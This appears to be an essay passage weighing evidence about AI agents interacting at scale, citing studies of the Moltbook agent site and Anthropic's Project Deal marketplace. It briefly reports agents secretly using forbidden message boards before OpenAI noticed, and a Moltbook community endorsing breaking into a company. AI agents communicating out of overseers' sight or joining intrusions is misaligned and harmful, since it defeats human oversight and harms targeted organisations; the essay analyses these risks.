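For most people, living with AI has so far been uneventful. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and almost all of them use models with full safeguards for short tasks. Their experience is reasonable evidence that such models are tolerable to live with, but weaker evidence about a world in which billions of agents deal with one another and pursue their own goals for years. An absence of known incidents is also less reassuring after July, because agents had been using forbidden message boards for about two months before OpenAI's security leaders understood what the boards were.

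Agents have had more contact with one another on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted far fewer active agents, about 185,000 in the first eight months, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. It found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities.

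*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 agents during the site's first weeks. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. Byrnes thinks human institutions depend on people who do this. But an agent that goes along with whatever its community approves of will go along with harmful acts if the community approves of them, and in July the community approved of breaking into a company.

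It is also unclear how much the agents on Moltbook really interact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be largely a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchanges. Some of the activity may not come from AIs acting alone. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Wiz whose title describes Moltbook as a network that "any human can control". Even if every post were genuine, agents chatting on a website have little to gain from harming people, so their good behaviour there would be weak evidence that they are safe.

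Trade is closer to the life among AIs that Barnett imagined. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* reports that the agents exchanged real goods and closed deals without human intervention, and that 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals totaled just over $4,000.

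The trial went smoothly, but everyone in it worked for the same company and the sums were small. Each agent also acted for a person and kept nothing for itself, so it had no reason to weigh honest trade against theft. The results support Barnett's view that AIs can take part in ordinary commerce, but are of little use for judging how AIs would behave if the money were their own.

Some participants did worse than others without any dishonesty. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. When both traded in the same market, Opus agents sold items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, each more than a tenth of the average deal's value of about $22. The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice the disadvantage. A person who dealt every day with slightly superhuman AIs could lose money in the same way on rent, insurance and wages, even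 if every AI kept its promises.
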